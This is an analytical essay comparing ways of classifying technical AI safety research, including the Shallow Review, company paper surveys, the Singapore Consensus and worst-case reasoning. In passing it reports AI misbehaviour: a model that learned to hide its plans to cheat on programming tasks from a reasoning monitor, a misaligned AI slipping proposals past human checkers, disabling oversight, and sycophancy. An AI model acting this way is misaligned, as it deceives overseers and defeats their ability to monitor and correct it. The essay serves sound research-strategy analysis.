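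Shah and colleagues base their choice of research on forecasts about AI progress. They see no fundamental obstacle that would stop AI at the human level, and in 2025 they found it plausible that powerful AI would arrive by 2030. They also think progress could speed up sharply once AI does research, but they expect no large jumps in general capability without a comparable increase in inputs such as computing power. If time may be short, a developer needs methods that fit into current ways of building AI. If capabilities grow without large jumps, the developer can test those methods along the way and leave the dangers of much more powerful systems until later.

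*Logical Induction* does badly under these assumptions because it is impractical and addresses no specific danger. Shah and colleagues say that longer-term bets, including basic theory of agents, are worth some investment, but leave these bets out of the main plan. Someone who expected powerful AI in 2060, or who expected sudden jumps that leave no time for testing, could read the same evidence and put theory first.

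Defenders of threat models can reply that every priority depends on some forecast. A donor who supports interpretability because it is a promising technique is still assuming that future AI will resemble the networks researchers can study today, and that there will be time to use what they learn. A company that works only on the faults of its current chatbot is assuming that worse faults will not appear suddenly. Sorting by threat model makes such assumptions explicit, so critics can challenge them, whereas sorting by technique leaves them unstated.

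Sorting research by threat model is useful for funding decisions, because funders have to set priorities. It is less suited to cataloguing papers, because a catalogue need not set priorities and the categories depend on forecasts of which dangers will arise. If every current forecast fails, *Circuit Tracing* will still be a paper about interpretability, but the list of dangers it might help with will have to change.

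## Sorting by technique and research agenda

Most working lists of safety research group it by technique, such as reading a model's internal activity (interpretability), setting two models to debate, or attacking a filter. The longest such list is the annual *Shallow Review*, which Gavin Leech and a few colleagues began in 2023. Arb Research published the third edition in 2025. The *Shallow Review* sorts research agendas rather than single papers, and its top-level categories have changed with each edition.

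### Three editions of the Shallow Review

The table matches each top-level category with its nearest successor.

| 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Understand existing models | Understand existing models | White-box safety; evaluations |
| Control the thing | Control the thing | Black-box safety |
| No category of its own | Safety by design | Safety by construction |
| Make AI solve it | Make AI solve it | Make AI solve it |
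| Theory | Theory | Theory; multi-agent first |
| Labs with miscellaneous efforts | Miscellaneous | Labs |

"Understand" and "control" are aims, and the same work can serve both. Activation engineering, for example, changes a model's internal activity while it runs. Researchers may do this to test a theory about what the activity means or to make the model behave better. In 2023 Leech set out to give each piece of work one place, but activation engineering got two entries, one under each aim. The first entry gives an estimate of about 15 full-time staff and the second about 20. Both list Alex Turner and Andy Zou, so adding the estimates would give 35 people for a group that may be little larger than 20.

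The 2025 edition sorts research by method instead of by these aims. Black-box research works with a model's inputs and outputs, and white-box research uses its internal workings. Arb Research says only that it changed the split to accommodate shifts in the field. The new split makes it clear where activation engineering belongs, and its main entry is now under white-box safety.

Other agendas also moved between categories. Guaranteed-safe AI aims for systems whose outputs provably meet a formal safety specification. Its forerunners were listed under "theory" in 2023, the agenda itself was under "control" in 2024, and it is now under "safety by construction". The study of strange model behaviour, such as odd reactions to particular tokens, moved from "understanding" to "black-box safety". Evaluations and red-teaming moved from "understanding" to a category of their own because there was so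 much work on both.

The scheme's new main division, between black-box and white-box safety, also fails to separate some work cleanly. Arb Research puts "steering" under black-box safety, although its description of steering includes manipulating a model's internal representations. It also counts the filters in *Constitutional Classifiers* as black-box work, but places under white-box safety a version that reuses the model's own representations to save computing power.

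The remaining categories use other criteria. "Make AI solve it" is defined by who supervises, "multi-agent first" by how many AI systems the research considers, and "labs" by who employs the researchers. This is why *Prover-Estimator Debate* appears both under a black-box heading and under debate, which belongs to "make AI solve it".

### What counts as an agenda

Arb Research writes in *Methodology* that shared aims, shared methods or "something sociological about leaders and collaborators" can hold an agenda together. The resulting agendas vary widely. Anthropic's work on circuits is a coherent programme, whereas "iterative alignment", the routine correction of model behaviour, has no leader, and many of the people doing it may not think of themselves as part of an agenda.

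Arb Research arranged about 70 agendas as a tree but let people and papers appear on several branches, because many belong to more than one agenda. This is the right decision for a directory, because someone who looks up debate should find all the work on debate, including work that also appears under other agendas.

Arb Research describes the 2025 agendas as "less charisma-based and more about solution type". Its 2023 list named some agendas after the people or groups working on them, such as "Redwood: control evaluations", "Levoso Algorithm Interpretability" (one person) and "The ronin sharp left turn crew" (perhaps two). By 2025 the first had become "control", the study of how to get useful work safely from a model that may be trying to sabotage it. That entry lists people at Redwood Research, the UK's AI Security Institute and three large companies.

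A method can continue after its best-known advocate leaves, so this is probably an improvement, though an incomplete one. "Brainlike-AGI safety" is still largely the programme of one researcher, Steve Byrnes, and in such cases the leader's name may be more informative than the technique's.

### Links and staff

The three editions contain about 200, 300 and 800 links. Arb Research attributes the latest jump both to searching harder and to growth in the field, which it puts at around 20% a year. Growth at that rate would have added about 60 links to the 2024 total, but the 2025 edition added about 500, so most of the increase must come from the search.

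That search collected every arXiv paper with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in its title or abstract, along with forum posts and the papers of about 120 safety researchers. It can easily miss relevant work by academics who use other terms. Language models first sorted more than 3,000 links, but they systematically left out material, so people went through the links again by hand. The team also tried automatic clustering and was unimpressed. Despite the manual review, a reader from the company AE Studio found that the company's entry gave invented titles for three real papers and cited a critique that did not seem to exist. The current version has the real titles.

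Arb Research estimates staffing in full-time equivalents, so two half-time researchers count as one. For 2025, it estimates more than 500 for iterative alignment, 100 to 200 for reverse-engineering models, and 50 to 100 for sparse coding, which breaks a model's internal activity into recognisable features. It estimates 10 to 50 for unlearning, 5 to 50 for control, and three for the learning-theoretic agenda, a mathematical programme.

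These ranges are too wide for fine comparisons. Control might have five times as many researchers as unlearning, or a tenth as many. Comparisons over time are also unreliable. Leech estimated about 1,000 people in 2023 for what is now iterative alignment. The later figure of "more than 500" is only a lower bound, so it does not show a decline. The evidence of real growth is stronger for capability evaluations, though the boundaries of that agenda may also have changed. Leech counted 13 people at one organisation and about 50 elsewhere, and *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) gives a figure of more than 100.

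### Company papers, a funder's call and an academic's list

Three smaller lists show how much a list's purpose affects its headings. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) aims to identify the research that AI companies would do anyway, so that other funders can avoid duplicating it. It covers 80 relevant papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and puts each paper in the single category that fits best.

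| Category | Papers |
|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 |
| Robustness | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | 9 |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 |
| Honest AI | 3 |
| Safety by design | 2 |
| Unlearning | 2 |
| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | 0 |

Model organisms are simple AI systems that researchers deliberately build to show a dangerous trait, much as biologists use mice.

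Unlike most lists of techniques, this one has two empty categories, because Delaney and colleagues took their headings from the wider field and then looked only at three companies. The search criteria also partly explain the zero for multi-agent safety. DeepMind helped produce *Melting Pot*, a set of tests for cooperation between agents, but the criteria excluded such papers for reasons such as a first author from elsewhere or a title without the right keywords. An earlier version of the study wrongly excluded some papers because of faults in its code.

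Enhancing human feedback, the largest category, includes both reinforcement learning from human feedback, which pays for itself by making chatbots more useful, and debate, which is far from ready for use. Delaney and colleagues expect companies to concentrate on the first kind of work. A funder who saw only the category's total of 31 papers could wrongly conclude that debate needs no outside money.

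Open Philanthropy, a large funder now called Coefficient Giving, published 21 research directions in early 2025 alongside a call for proposals, and planned to give out $40 million. It grouped the directions roughly into five clusters: adversarial machine learning (five directions), sophisticated misbehaviour in language models (five), model transparency (seven), trust from first principles (two) and alternative approaches (two). It starred eight directions of special interest and marked two to warn applicants of a high bar.

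Half of the starred entries are in adversarial machine learning, where one team tries to make a system reliably safe and another tries to break it. The second cluster groups research by the failure it studies, such as a model that pretends to be aligned during training, so the list is not purely one of techniques. A funder has little reason to mind this mix, since applicants only need to recognise the kind of project it wants.

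*Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* (2025), by a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, has eight categories: alignment, security, robustness, interpretability, formal methods, evaluation and deployment, model governance, and socio-technical factors. It divides the field by research area, "not threat models or model lifecycle stages". The headings do not follow this strictly, since deployment is a stage in a system's life and one alignment topic, "optimization pressure & failure modes", resembles a threat model.

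The list includes subjects that a survey of companies easily misses. Under formal methods, for instance, it has a topic for the theory of how agents should reason and decide, where *Logical Induction* fits naturally. The author attributes some of the difference from Delaney and colleagues to an academic background, and warns that the amount of detail on a topic reflects how familiar the author is with it, not how important it is.

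### Where unlearning goes

Unlearning is an example of how much these lists differ. It has no entry in the 2023 *Shallow Review*. The 2024 edition only cross-references it under "surgical model edits", part of controlling the model. The 2025 edition makes it an agenda under black-box safety, although Arb Research calls it a mixture of black-box and white-box approaches. Of the 18 outputs in that entry, Arb Research labels five "mostly black-box" and eight, the largest group, "mostly white-box". Two more papers on unlearning are listed under sparse coding, which is white-box.

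Delaney and colleagues give unlearning its own category, which contains two papers. Open Philanthropy puts it under adversarial machine learning and also mentions it as a possible application of white-box techniques. The CHAI researcher's list puts it under interpretability, in a heading shared with model editing.

Classification schemes place unlearning differently because they differ on what is essential to the work. It may be grouped with interpretability because editing a model's knowledge seems to require knowing where that knowledge is. It belongs with attacks and defences if the main question is whether an attacker can recover the knowledge. A company deciding what to fund can treat it as a product feature and ignore how it works internally. None of these placements is mistaken, but a search for "unlearning research" will return different papers from each list.

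### Two papers that mix methods

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* strengthens the case for Open Philanthropy's placement. Lee and colleagues judged their method by whether a removed skill returns after a little fine-tuning, which tests a defence against an attack. The distillation step requires no knowledge of the unlearned model's internals, so "black-box" is also fair. Interpretability is a poor fit, and "model editing" is not quite right because in the basic method the final network is a new one that never had the skill. Arb Research files the paper among "pre-training interventions" within unlearning, which makes sense only if one considers the new network's training and ignores the unlearned model that came before it.

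*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, by Wang and colleagues, is much harder to place in a single category. The fine-tuning and the later repair with good examples were black-box work, and the comparison of internal features was white-box work. Arb Research lists the paper under two black-box categories, character training and emergent misalignment, and one white-box category, model diffing (the study of what fine-tuning changes inside a model). It also lists the paper among OpenAI's outputs.

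The study came out too late for Delaney and colleagues to include, but under their headings it could be mechanistic interpretability or model organisms of misalignment. The rule of one category per paper would force a choice, and I would expect two careful readers to disagree about which fits better. Small categories are very sensitive to such disagreements. Adding the study would double model organisms from one paper to two, but would only raise interpretability from 19 to 20.

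### What a list of techniques is good for

People who use the same technique share tools, training and problems. A student who has learned to find features in a model can find 44 recent outputs, people to contact and the main criticisms in the entry for sparse coding. According to one listed critique, sparse autoencoders, the usual tool for finding features, learn different features even when trained on the same data. This is a reason for caution about every result that depends on them, whatever danger the research addresses. A list sorted by threat model would scatter the papers that use them and make this shared weakness harder to see.

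Sorting by technique also helps to predict who will do the work. Delaney and colleagues considered how each approach affects a company's reputation, its regulatory burden and the usefulness of its products. They expected little growth in company research on model organisms, partly because evidence of dangerous behaviour could invite regulation or legal liability. Such a prediction would be hard to make for "misalignment" as a whole, because companies have much stronger commercial reasons to do some kinds of alignment research than others.

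The weakness of sorting by technique is that many researchers may work on a technique that does little about the danger the reader cares about. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that unlearning has shown promise for privacy and data removal. But success at deleting one person's records is weak evidence that unlearning can delete a model's ability to help with a biological weapon. Delaney and colleagues left privacy work out of their count for this reason, whereas a simple count of papers on "unlearning" would include both kinds of work.

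One reader of the CHAI researcher's taxonomy tried to address this gap by turning it into a spreadsheet with columns for others to fill in, including whether work on each topic reduces the risk of catastrophe and how it is supposed to do so. Arb Research writes a short "theory of change" for most agendas, but like its problem tags, this describes what a technique would achieve if it worked. In 2025, Open Philanthropy said it had found few cases where interpretability methods did better than black-box ones, so it starred research that applies interpretability methods to realistic tasks, where the two can be compared.

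Techniques that compete to solve the same problem may also be listed far apart. Suppose a developer plans to release a model's weights but wants to stop people from using the model to make weapons. Filters around the model would help little, because anyone running it can remove them. The developer could instead filter dangerous material out of the training data or use unlearning afterwards. Delaney and colleagues thought data filtering was likely to be less effective, since a model might infer the missing facts and might lose useful abilities. Arb Research's entry on filtering gives the opposite argument, that a model which never learned the material is harder to tamper with. Lee and colleagues used retraining on perfectly filtered data as the standard for their own method to match. The developer needs to see these three positions together, but the *Shallow Review* lists data filtering and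 unlearning as separate agendas, each with its own staff estimate and list of critics.

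## Sorting by lifecycle stage and layer of intervention

Data filtering, unlearning and chatbot filters can all help keep people from using a model to make weapons, but they act at different stages of the model's lifecycle. They also act on different layers, which may be the model's weights, the software around it, its users or society. A method's stage does not always determine its layer, though people often merge the two because early methods tend to change the weights and late ones tend not to.

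| Method | Stage | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | Data collection | Weights, by way of the data |
| Unlearning | Training | Weights |
| Red-teaming | Testing | None |
| Screening a chatbot's inputs and outputs | Use | Surrounding software |
| Suspending a criminal's account | Use | Users |
| Retraining a model after an incident | Repair | Weights |
| Screening orders for synthetic DNA | Any | Society |

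Screening a chatbot and suspending an account happen at the same stage but act on different layers. Methods that change the same layer can also be used at different stages, as with unlearning and retraining after an incident. Red-teaming doesn't belong to any layer because it finds faults without changing anything. DNA screening works whether or not the attacker used AI, so it isn't tied to a particular stage.

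### The Singapore Consensus

More than 100 researchers and officials from 11 countries met in Singapore in April 2025 to agree on priorities for technical safety research. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) grouped these priorities into three areas. Risk assessment measures how likely and severe harms are, development covers technical work before release, and control covers monitoring and intervention after release. After another meeting in May 2026, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) published a second edition in July that made societal resilience a fourth area. Both editions leave out policy research.

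| Area | Headings in 2025 | Headings in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Audits and benchmarks; downstream impact; secure evaluation infrastructure; system safety; metrology; dangerous capabilities and propensities; loss of control | System evaluations; system safety; downstream impact; loss of control; secure evaluation infrastructure |
| Development | Specification and validation; design and implementation; verification | The same three |
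| Control | Monitoring AI systems; monitoring the AI ecosystem; societal resilience | Monitoring and intervention; highly capable systems |
| Societal resilience | Not a separate area | Monitoring the AI ecosystem; incident response; infrastructure and institutions for AI agents |

Metrology is the science of measurement. System safety concerns the organisation around a model, including whether a worrying test result reaches senior managers. Monitoring the ecosystem means tracking AI systems, their outputs and their uses across society.

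Bengio and colleagues justify the fourth area by pointing to the growing number of incidents, which they take as evidence that society must prepare for failures as well as try to prevent harm. Open-weight models strengthen the case because anyone can download them and remove their filters, and by common benchmarks they are only 3 to 12 months behind the best closed models.

Tracking AI-generated content, responding to incidents, checking the identity of AI agents, and monitoring users all moved from control to societal resilience in the 2026 edition. The last move is the most surprising, because in both editions user monitoring means that a chatbot provider watches for malicious users on its own service after deployment. The 2025 edition grouped this work with monitoring systems, while the 2026 edition groups it with monitoring society. The new area therefore introduces a second principle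 of division. Development and control differ in when they happen, whereas control and societal resilience both happen after deployment and differ in what they act on. A company that regards control as its own job and societal resilience as the government's could overlook user monitoring, which only the company can do.

Research on whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer moved from verification to control. Either category is reasonable because a developer can use the reasoning both to check a finished model and to monitor it in use. Some topics, including model organisms, no longer have their own headings, while others, such as interaction between AI agents, now do. The two price-fixing trading agents would now fit under institutions for AI agents, where Bengio and colleagues discuss adapting market rules to AI participants.

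The development and control stages can also overlap. AI companies use their strongest models internally before releasing them, including to build new models and run safety evaluations, so a model can be in use while it is still being developed. Bengio and colleagues place research on tracking these internal uses under societal resilience.

### Defence in depth

Both editions base their structure on defence in depth, the engineering principle of using several safeguards so that one catches what another misses. Hendrycks and colleagues expressed the same idea by comparing their four categories to slices of Swiss cheese. Neither edition gives numbers, but a simple calculation shows the appeal. Suppose a system has three safeguards, and each misses one attack in ten. If the misses are independent, meaning that an attack that gets past one safeguard is no more likely than any other to get past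 the next, then all three miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 of attacks, or one in a thousand. A single safeguard would have to be 99.9% reliable to match this, and nobody may know how to build one.

Now suppose that each safeguard still misses one attack in ten, but that a share *s* of all attacks defeats all three for the same reason. If the remaining misses are independent, the share of attacks that get through is

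s + (1 − s) × ((0.1 − s) / (1 − s))³

If *s* is 1%, the result is about 1.07%, nearly eleven times the original figure. Adding more safeguards with the same weakness cannot bring the result below 1%.

Even a failure rate of one in a thousand may be too high if attackers can keep trying. At that rate, someone who makes a thousand independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Bengio and colleagues cite a competition in which people found more than 60,000 ways past the safeguards of 19 AI products.

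Shared weaknesses are easy to create by accident. If a company trains an input filter and an output filter on the same written rules, both may miss a danger that the rules leave out. Safeguards at different stages can also interfere with each other. Song and colleagues describe a model that wrote down its plans to cheat on programming tasks. When the developer trained it not to make such plans, it learned to disguise them. The training damaged a safeguard meant for when the model is in use, because a monitor can no longer rely on the model's written reasoning.

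A list of safeguards by stage cannot show how well they work together. Both editions suggest research on the joint success rate of combined control methods, which a developer would need to know before relying on a figure of one in a thousand.

### The alignment cycle

Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *AI Alignment*, a survey they revised in February 2024, arranged research in a loop. Forward alignment trains a system to meet a set of requirements. Backward alignment checks the system, sets rules for its use and revises the requirements, which then guide the next round of training. Each half has two parts:

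- **Learning from feedback** (forward) is about how to give feedback on a system's behaviour and train on it. It includes reinforcement learning from human feedback and scalable oversight.
- **Learning under distribution shift** (forward) is about keeping a system aligned when its inputs differ from those in training.
- **Assurance** (backward) is about gaining confidence in a system through evaluations, red-teaming and interpretability.
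- **Governance** (backward) is about rules and oversight by governments, companies and outside bodies.

The loop improves on a simple timeline because the last stage can lead back to the first. If people discover after release that a developer asked for the wrong behaviour, fixing the fault means changing the requirements and training again.

Ji and colleagues distinguish forward alignment, which means making a system aligned, from backward alignment, which means finding out whether it is. These are not lifecycle stages, because in their account backward alignment takes place before, during and after training, and after deployment. For example, a red-team attack halfway through training counts as backward alignment, and training the model on the results counts as forward alignment.

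Ji and colleagues say that their two forward parts roughly correspond to outer and inner alignment but are clearer because they refer to what researchers do. This is partly right, since it is much easier to tell whether a team is improving feedback or varying the inputs than where a bad goal came from.

The survey also names four objectives: robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality. Interpretability here also requires that a system conceal nothing. Controllability means people can direct the system and intervene when necessary, and ethicality means the system respects moral standards and social values.

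A table in the survey matches research directions to these objectives. For example, debate mainly serves controllability and, to a lesser extent, interpretability, while red-teaming mainly serves robustness and ethicality. The survey therefore classifies each direction by purpose as well as by stage in the cycle. The objectives are less useful for classifying governance work, because every governance entry serves all four.

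### Company research before and after release

Researchers can divide work by stage to check whether one stage gets too little attention. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities. The study began with 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. A search for words such as "safety", "bias" and "testing" narrowed the set by about half, and a language model then removed about two-thirds of the rest, leaving 1,178 papers on safety and reliability. A language model also put each paper in one of eight categories based on its title and abstract.

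Strauss and colleagues conclude that company research increasingly concentrates on work before deployment, namely alignment and testing. They also searched for subjects that matter in deployment, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion, and found them in only 4% of company papers (67 of 1,527, after adjusting for shared authorship) and 6% of university papers. However, these are percentages of all generative AI papers, not just those on safety. Most AI research is not about safety, so the company figure would be low even if companies divided their safety research evenly between pre-deployment and deployment.

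The main finding depends heavily on the labels. The study sorted papers into eight topics rather than assigning each paper a stage, and only two topics have a stage in their names: "Alignment (Pre-Deployment)" and "Post-Deployment Risks and Model Traits". Every paper that the language model labelled as alignment therefore counted as work before deployment, even though this category includes deception and reward hacking, which also occur in deployed systems. Strauss and colleagues acknowledge that several papers on persuasion and sycophancy (excessive agreement with users) ended up under alignment or other headings, although their own definitions put both subjects after deployment.

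In a rough check of the testing category, two language models classified only 15 to 35% of its papers as dealing substantively with deployed systems, but both left many papers unclassified. One model assigned most of its unclassified papers to the earlier stage, but only "when pushed", so those assignments are weak evidence.

The keyword search has a different problem, because it identifies a paper's subject rather than its lifecycle stage. A test of an unreleased model on clinicians' questions would count as medical, while a paper on protecting a chatbot in daily use might match none of the search terms. Strauss and colleagues report that only four papers in their database deal with moderation and filtering. *Constitutional Classifiers*, a January 2025 company paper about such a filter, is not one of the four. Either the database lacked it or the sorting put it in another category.

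Better labels would probably shrink the gap without closing it, because the strongest argument for a gap doesn't depend on labels. Companies have the records of how people use their systems, outsiders can see very little of them, and a company has good reason not to publish evidence that someone could use against it in court. A count of papers may also miss research, since a company may study its deployed systems closely and keep the results to itself. In that case, the shortage is of public knowledge more than of research.

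### Two defences against misuse

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* describes a method that trains a new network to imitate an unlearned model. The method is easier to classify by stage than by technique. It produces new weights before release, so it belongs to development. Within development, Bengio and colleagues discuss unlearning under two headings, one on avoiding hazardous capabilities and one on safer open-weight models.

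The heading on open-weight models also covers filtering training data, so a developer can use it to compare two options that the *Shallow Review* lists separately. In one study, removing information about biological hazards from the training data made a model over ten times more resistant to relearning it than methods applied after training did. When other researchers attacked existing tamper-resistant unlearning methods, these withstood only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. Lee and colleagues set out to fix this weakness.

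The same method could also repair a model after deployment. A company that finds a dangerous skill in a chatbot already in use could remove the skill by unlearning, distil the result into a new model and replace the old one. It could not replace copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

*Constitutional Classifiers* is harder to place. The company trains the filters before release, but they act during use, so a scheme has to specify whether it sorts by when the researchers work or by when the safeguard acts. The placement also depends on what counts as the system, as Song and colleagues point out with a filter that blocks questions about bioweapons. If the system is the language model alone, the filter controls it from outside, but if the system includes the filter, building the filter is development. (Their caption gives the areas as 2 and 1, apparently a misprint for 3 and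 2.) Under the glossary definitions in both editions, an AI system may include content filters, which would make the paper development. Yet both editions discuss filtering a chatbot's responses under the category of control.

The filters are easier to classify by layer than by stage, because they belong to the software around the model and don't change its weights. Filtering and unlearning also work well together because they act on different layers. If a disguised question gets past the filter, it reaches a model that lacks the knowledge to answer it. The two defences fail for different reasons, so their failures are likely to be more independent than those of two filters trained on the same rules. They are not fully independent, because a developer who overlooks a danger will leave it out of both.

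### Who should act, and when

This scheme is most useful for showing institutions where they can act. Bengio and colleagues include an index of research priorities for seven policy concerns. For biological and chemical weapons, it lists studies of how much a model helps an attacker (risk assessment), data filtering and unlearning (development), and screening of DNA orders (societal resilience). A government with no influence over a foreign developer can still support the screening. For child sexual abuse material, the index describes the science as comparatively mature and says the main obstacle is getting companies to adopt it, a problem that more research would do little to solve.

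Lifecycle stages suit a consensus document because people can agree on when to act without agreeing on why AI systems are dangerous. Song and colleagues report that some experts find loss of control within the next several years implausible, while others find it likely. The first group can support monitoring research to catch criminals, and the second to catch a model working against its developers, but they would spend the money differently. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that not all contributors agree on how to rank the priorities, and the headings don't show where the contributors differ.

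Sorting by stage can also hide disagreement over the cause of a single failure. Sycophancy appears in the 2026 edition under specification, because training a chatbot to win users' approval can teach it to pander to their opinions. It appears again under risk assessment, because OpenAI's evaluations in April 2025 failed to detect how sycophantic GPT-4o had become. Better training goals and better tests would both help, but deciding which matters more requires a view about the cause. Both editions note that most current research treats alignment simply as making AI behave as intended, since scientists know little about what goals, if any, these systems have. By that standard, a model that behaves well only because it expects a grader to reward it counts as aligned while the good behaviour lasts.

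Basic theory doesn't belong to any stage of the lifecycle. Ji and colleagues cite *Logical Induction* in an overview of theoretical work that they keep outside the four parts of their cycle. Song and colleagues gave the theory of idealised agents and corrigibility a shared heading, but placed it under control, the area for tools that act on a system after it has been built. The second edition no longer has that heading.

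## Prosaic or foundational, average case or worst case

Basic theory such as *Logical Induction* is easier to place in a scheme that sorts research by its assumptions and its standard for success than in a list of topics. A list of topics would group together two teams that study how to stop AI systems from deceiving people. But one team may assume that future systems will resemble today's language models while the other does not, and they may disagree about whether a safeguard that nearly always works is good enough.

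### Will future AI resemble present AI?

In 2016 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano used the term "prosaic AGI" for a system that can do what people do but involves no fundamentally new ideas about how intelligence works. Prosaic alignment is research that assumes advanced AI will be built with methods much like today's. "Prosaic" describes the AI, so the research itself can be highly abstract.

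Foundational research is work on the basic theory of agency, goals and reasoning, done before or apart from work on any particular system. Its best-known programme is agent foundations, which developed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley and produced *Logical Induction*. According to Arb Research, agent foundations researchers want to know what it means for an agent to be aligned, whatever the agent is made of. They look for impossibility results and conditions that any aligned system must meet, and hope eventually to design systems that stay safe when they reflect on themselves.

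Christiano put the chance of prosaic AGI above 10%, because learning algorithms with enough data and computing power had done surprisingly well compared with approaches that require an understanding of thought. He argued that nobody would know how to align such a system. Suppose developers train an AI to run a business for maximum profit. While the AI is weak, shareholders and courts can restrain it. Once it is much more powerful than they are, it needs to serve people's actual wishes, but reinforcement learning only lets developers optimise something easy to calculate. Building the system would not teach developers how to close this gap, since prosaic AGI by definition involves no new ideas about intelligence.

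Waiting to learn which design developers will use gains researchers little, and Christiano gave an upper limit for the gain. If researchers work on the likeliest design, which has probability p, knowing the right design in advance would make their work at most 1/p times as productive. With four equally likely designs, that is a factor of four. Christiano also thought an early AGI was more likely to be prosaic, and he guessed that an hour of alignment work was perhaps ten times as important if AI arrived within 15 years as it would be if AI arrived later.

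MIRI's researchers started from a different premise, that present methods lack the concepts needed to say what a safe agent is. Nate Soares illustrated this in 2015 with chess. In 1950 Claude Shannon could describe a program that would play perfectly, given unlimited computing power, by searching every line of play. The remaining problem was to make it efficient. Nobody can describe the corresponding program for a safe general-purpose AI, so something more basic than efficiency seems to be missing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, objected to Christiano's proposals on related grounds. He argued that training a system to do X produces a system that mostly does X, with some odd departures, and that a plan to build a powerful system out of many such parts has to explain why the departures won't compound.

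Christiano answered the general charge that prosaic alignment is infeasible. Calling a problem unsolvable is a claim about every possible solution, and he thought no existing argument came close to proving it. If prosaic alignment were infeasible, that would be extremely important to know, because developers could not catch up on alignment after building AGI and would have to coordinate to prevent a catastrophe. This is a good reason to attempt prosaic work, but it is a weaker answer to Soares, since people can work on a problem for years with the wrong concepts and learn little from failing.

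Events since 2016 favour Christiano's forecast. The strongest AI systems are still neural networks trained on huge amounts of data, and agent foundations makes up a falling share of the field's papers. But the fact that developers build AI this way is no evidence that anyone can align it.

Institutions don't divide neatly along these lines either. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, a talk from 2016, presents a project based on the premise that future AI may share many qualities with present machine learning. Taylor (2016) sets out the project's agenda, which covers eight research areas. Under this agenda, a method is unsatisfactory in the long term if it works only because the system has not discovered a certain fact or thought of a certain strategy. Research can therefore make prosaic assumptions and still set a very high standard for success.

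### Average loss and largest loss

Let ℓ(x) be the loss when a system receives input x. Let D be the distribution of inputs that the system meets in use, and let S be a set of inputs that it is supposed to handle. Then:

average-case loss = expected value of ℓ(x) when x is drawn from D

worst-case loss = largest value of ℓ(x) for any x in S

Average-case research tries to make the first quantity small, and worst-case research tries to make the second small. The first depends on the choice of D, and the second on the choice of S. D may change after release, which makes an old average misleading. S may be too narrow to include the attack that matters, or so broad that no useful system could pass.

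If a chatbot fails once per million uses and people use it a billion times, the expected number of failures is 1,000. That would hardly matter if the failures were typos, but even one failure would be intolerable if it helped someone release a pathogen.

An average can account for severity by assigning a catastrophe an enormous loss, but the average is then very hard to measure. To keep the chance of even one catastrophe in a billion uses below 1%, the failure rate has to be below about one in 100 billion. A tester who sees no failures needs about 3/p tests to be 95% confident the rate is below p, which here means 300 billion tests, or 300 for every real use. Even then, tests drawn from ordinary use would provide little information about how the system would handle an attacker who searches for the one input that works. Evidence about such rare failures has to come mainly from deliberate attacks,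 proofs, or an understanding of the system's internal workings.

In 2021 Christiano defined a situation as low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so that people care only about average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. A chatbot that writes product descriptions meets this condition because its mistakes do little harm and the developer can correct them in the next round of training. The condition fails for an AI that could disable its own oversight, because a single decision could prevent any further corrections.

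Christiano used the condition to separate the search for a good training objective, roughly outer alignment, from the problem of rare but disastrous failures. The condition applies to a system in a particular setting, so the same model might meet it when writing product descriptions for one customer but not when helping to run a power grid for another.

### Reasons for assuming the worst

Shlegeris (2021) argues in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* that researchers adopt worst-case assumptions for several reasons and often confuse these reasons. Which reason a researcher has matters when someone objects that a danger is far-fetched.

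If an adversary is searching for a flaw, it doesn't help that the flaw is rare. Ten clever people who check a misaligned AI's proposals will probably miss the one it designed to get past them, and blocking some of its strategies achieves little if others remain. Rarity does help if the worry is only that training might happen to produce a misaligned model. The training algorithm does not search for misaligned models in particular, so the risk depends on how common they are among the models it could find. If half of those were aligned, the developer would have an even chance of getting an aligned one. Shlegeris had confused these two arguments himself a few days before writing the essay.

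Other researchers assume the worst case to find a general solution. A cryptographer assumes that an eavesdropper reads every message, although most messages go unread. A method that works under that assumption also works in easier conditions. Similarly, a researcher might assume that no interpretability tools exist to develop an alternative. A reader commenting on *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* adds that the worst case is often far easier to think about than a realistic one.

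A researcher may also focus on bad scenarios because work on them would make the most difference. Suppose the chance of success, p, is a logistic function of the progress made on alignment minus the difficulty of the problem. A little more progress then raises p in proportion to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50% but only 0.0099, about 25 times less, when p is 1% or 99%. This is a reason to work on scenarios worse than expected only for researchers who expect success, since those who expect failure should work on better ones.

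Finally, many unlikely dangers can add up to a serious risk. Shlegeris doubts that a terrorist will join a data-labeling team and poison an AI's training data, but thinks there may be 100 other scenarios about as plausible. If these scenarios were independent and each had a 0.1% chance of happening, the chance of at least one happening would be about 10%.

One reader complained that the essay was a list with no clear common thread. Two questions that Shlegeris credits to Mary Phuong partly provide one: whether things will in fact go badly, and which possibilities most deserve work. The argument about adversaries is an answer to the first question, but the cryptographer's reason is an answer only to the second, because a cryptographer can agree that nobody is listening and still do the same work.

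"Worst-case" can also refer to outcomes. *An introduction to worst-case AI safety* uses it for measures that reduce the risk of particularly bad outcomes, as an alternative to focusing on alignment with human values. A project could have that aim and still judge its methods by their average performance.

### Ngo's labels in the Shallow Review

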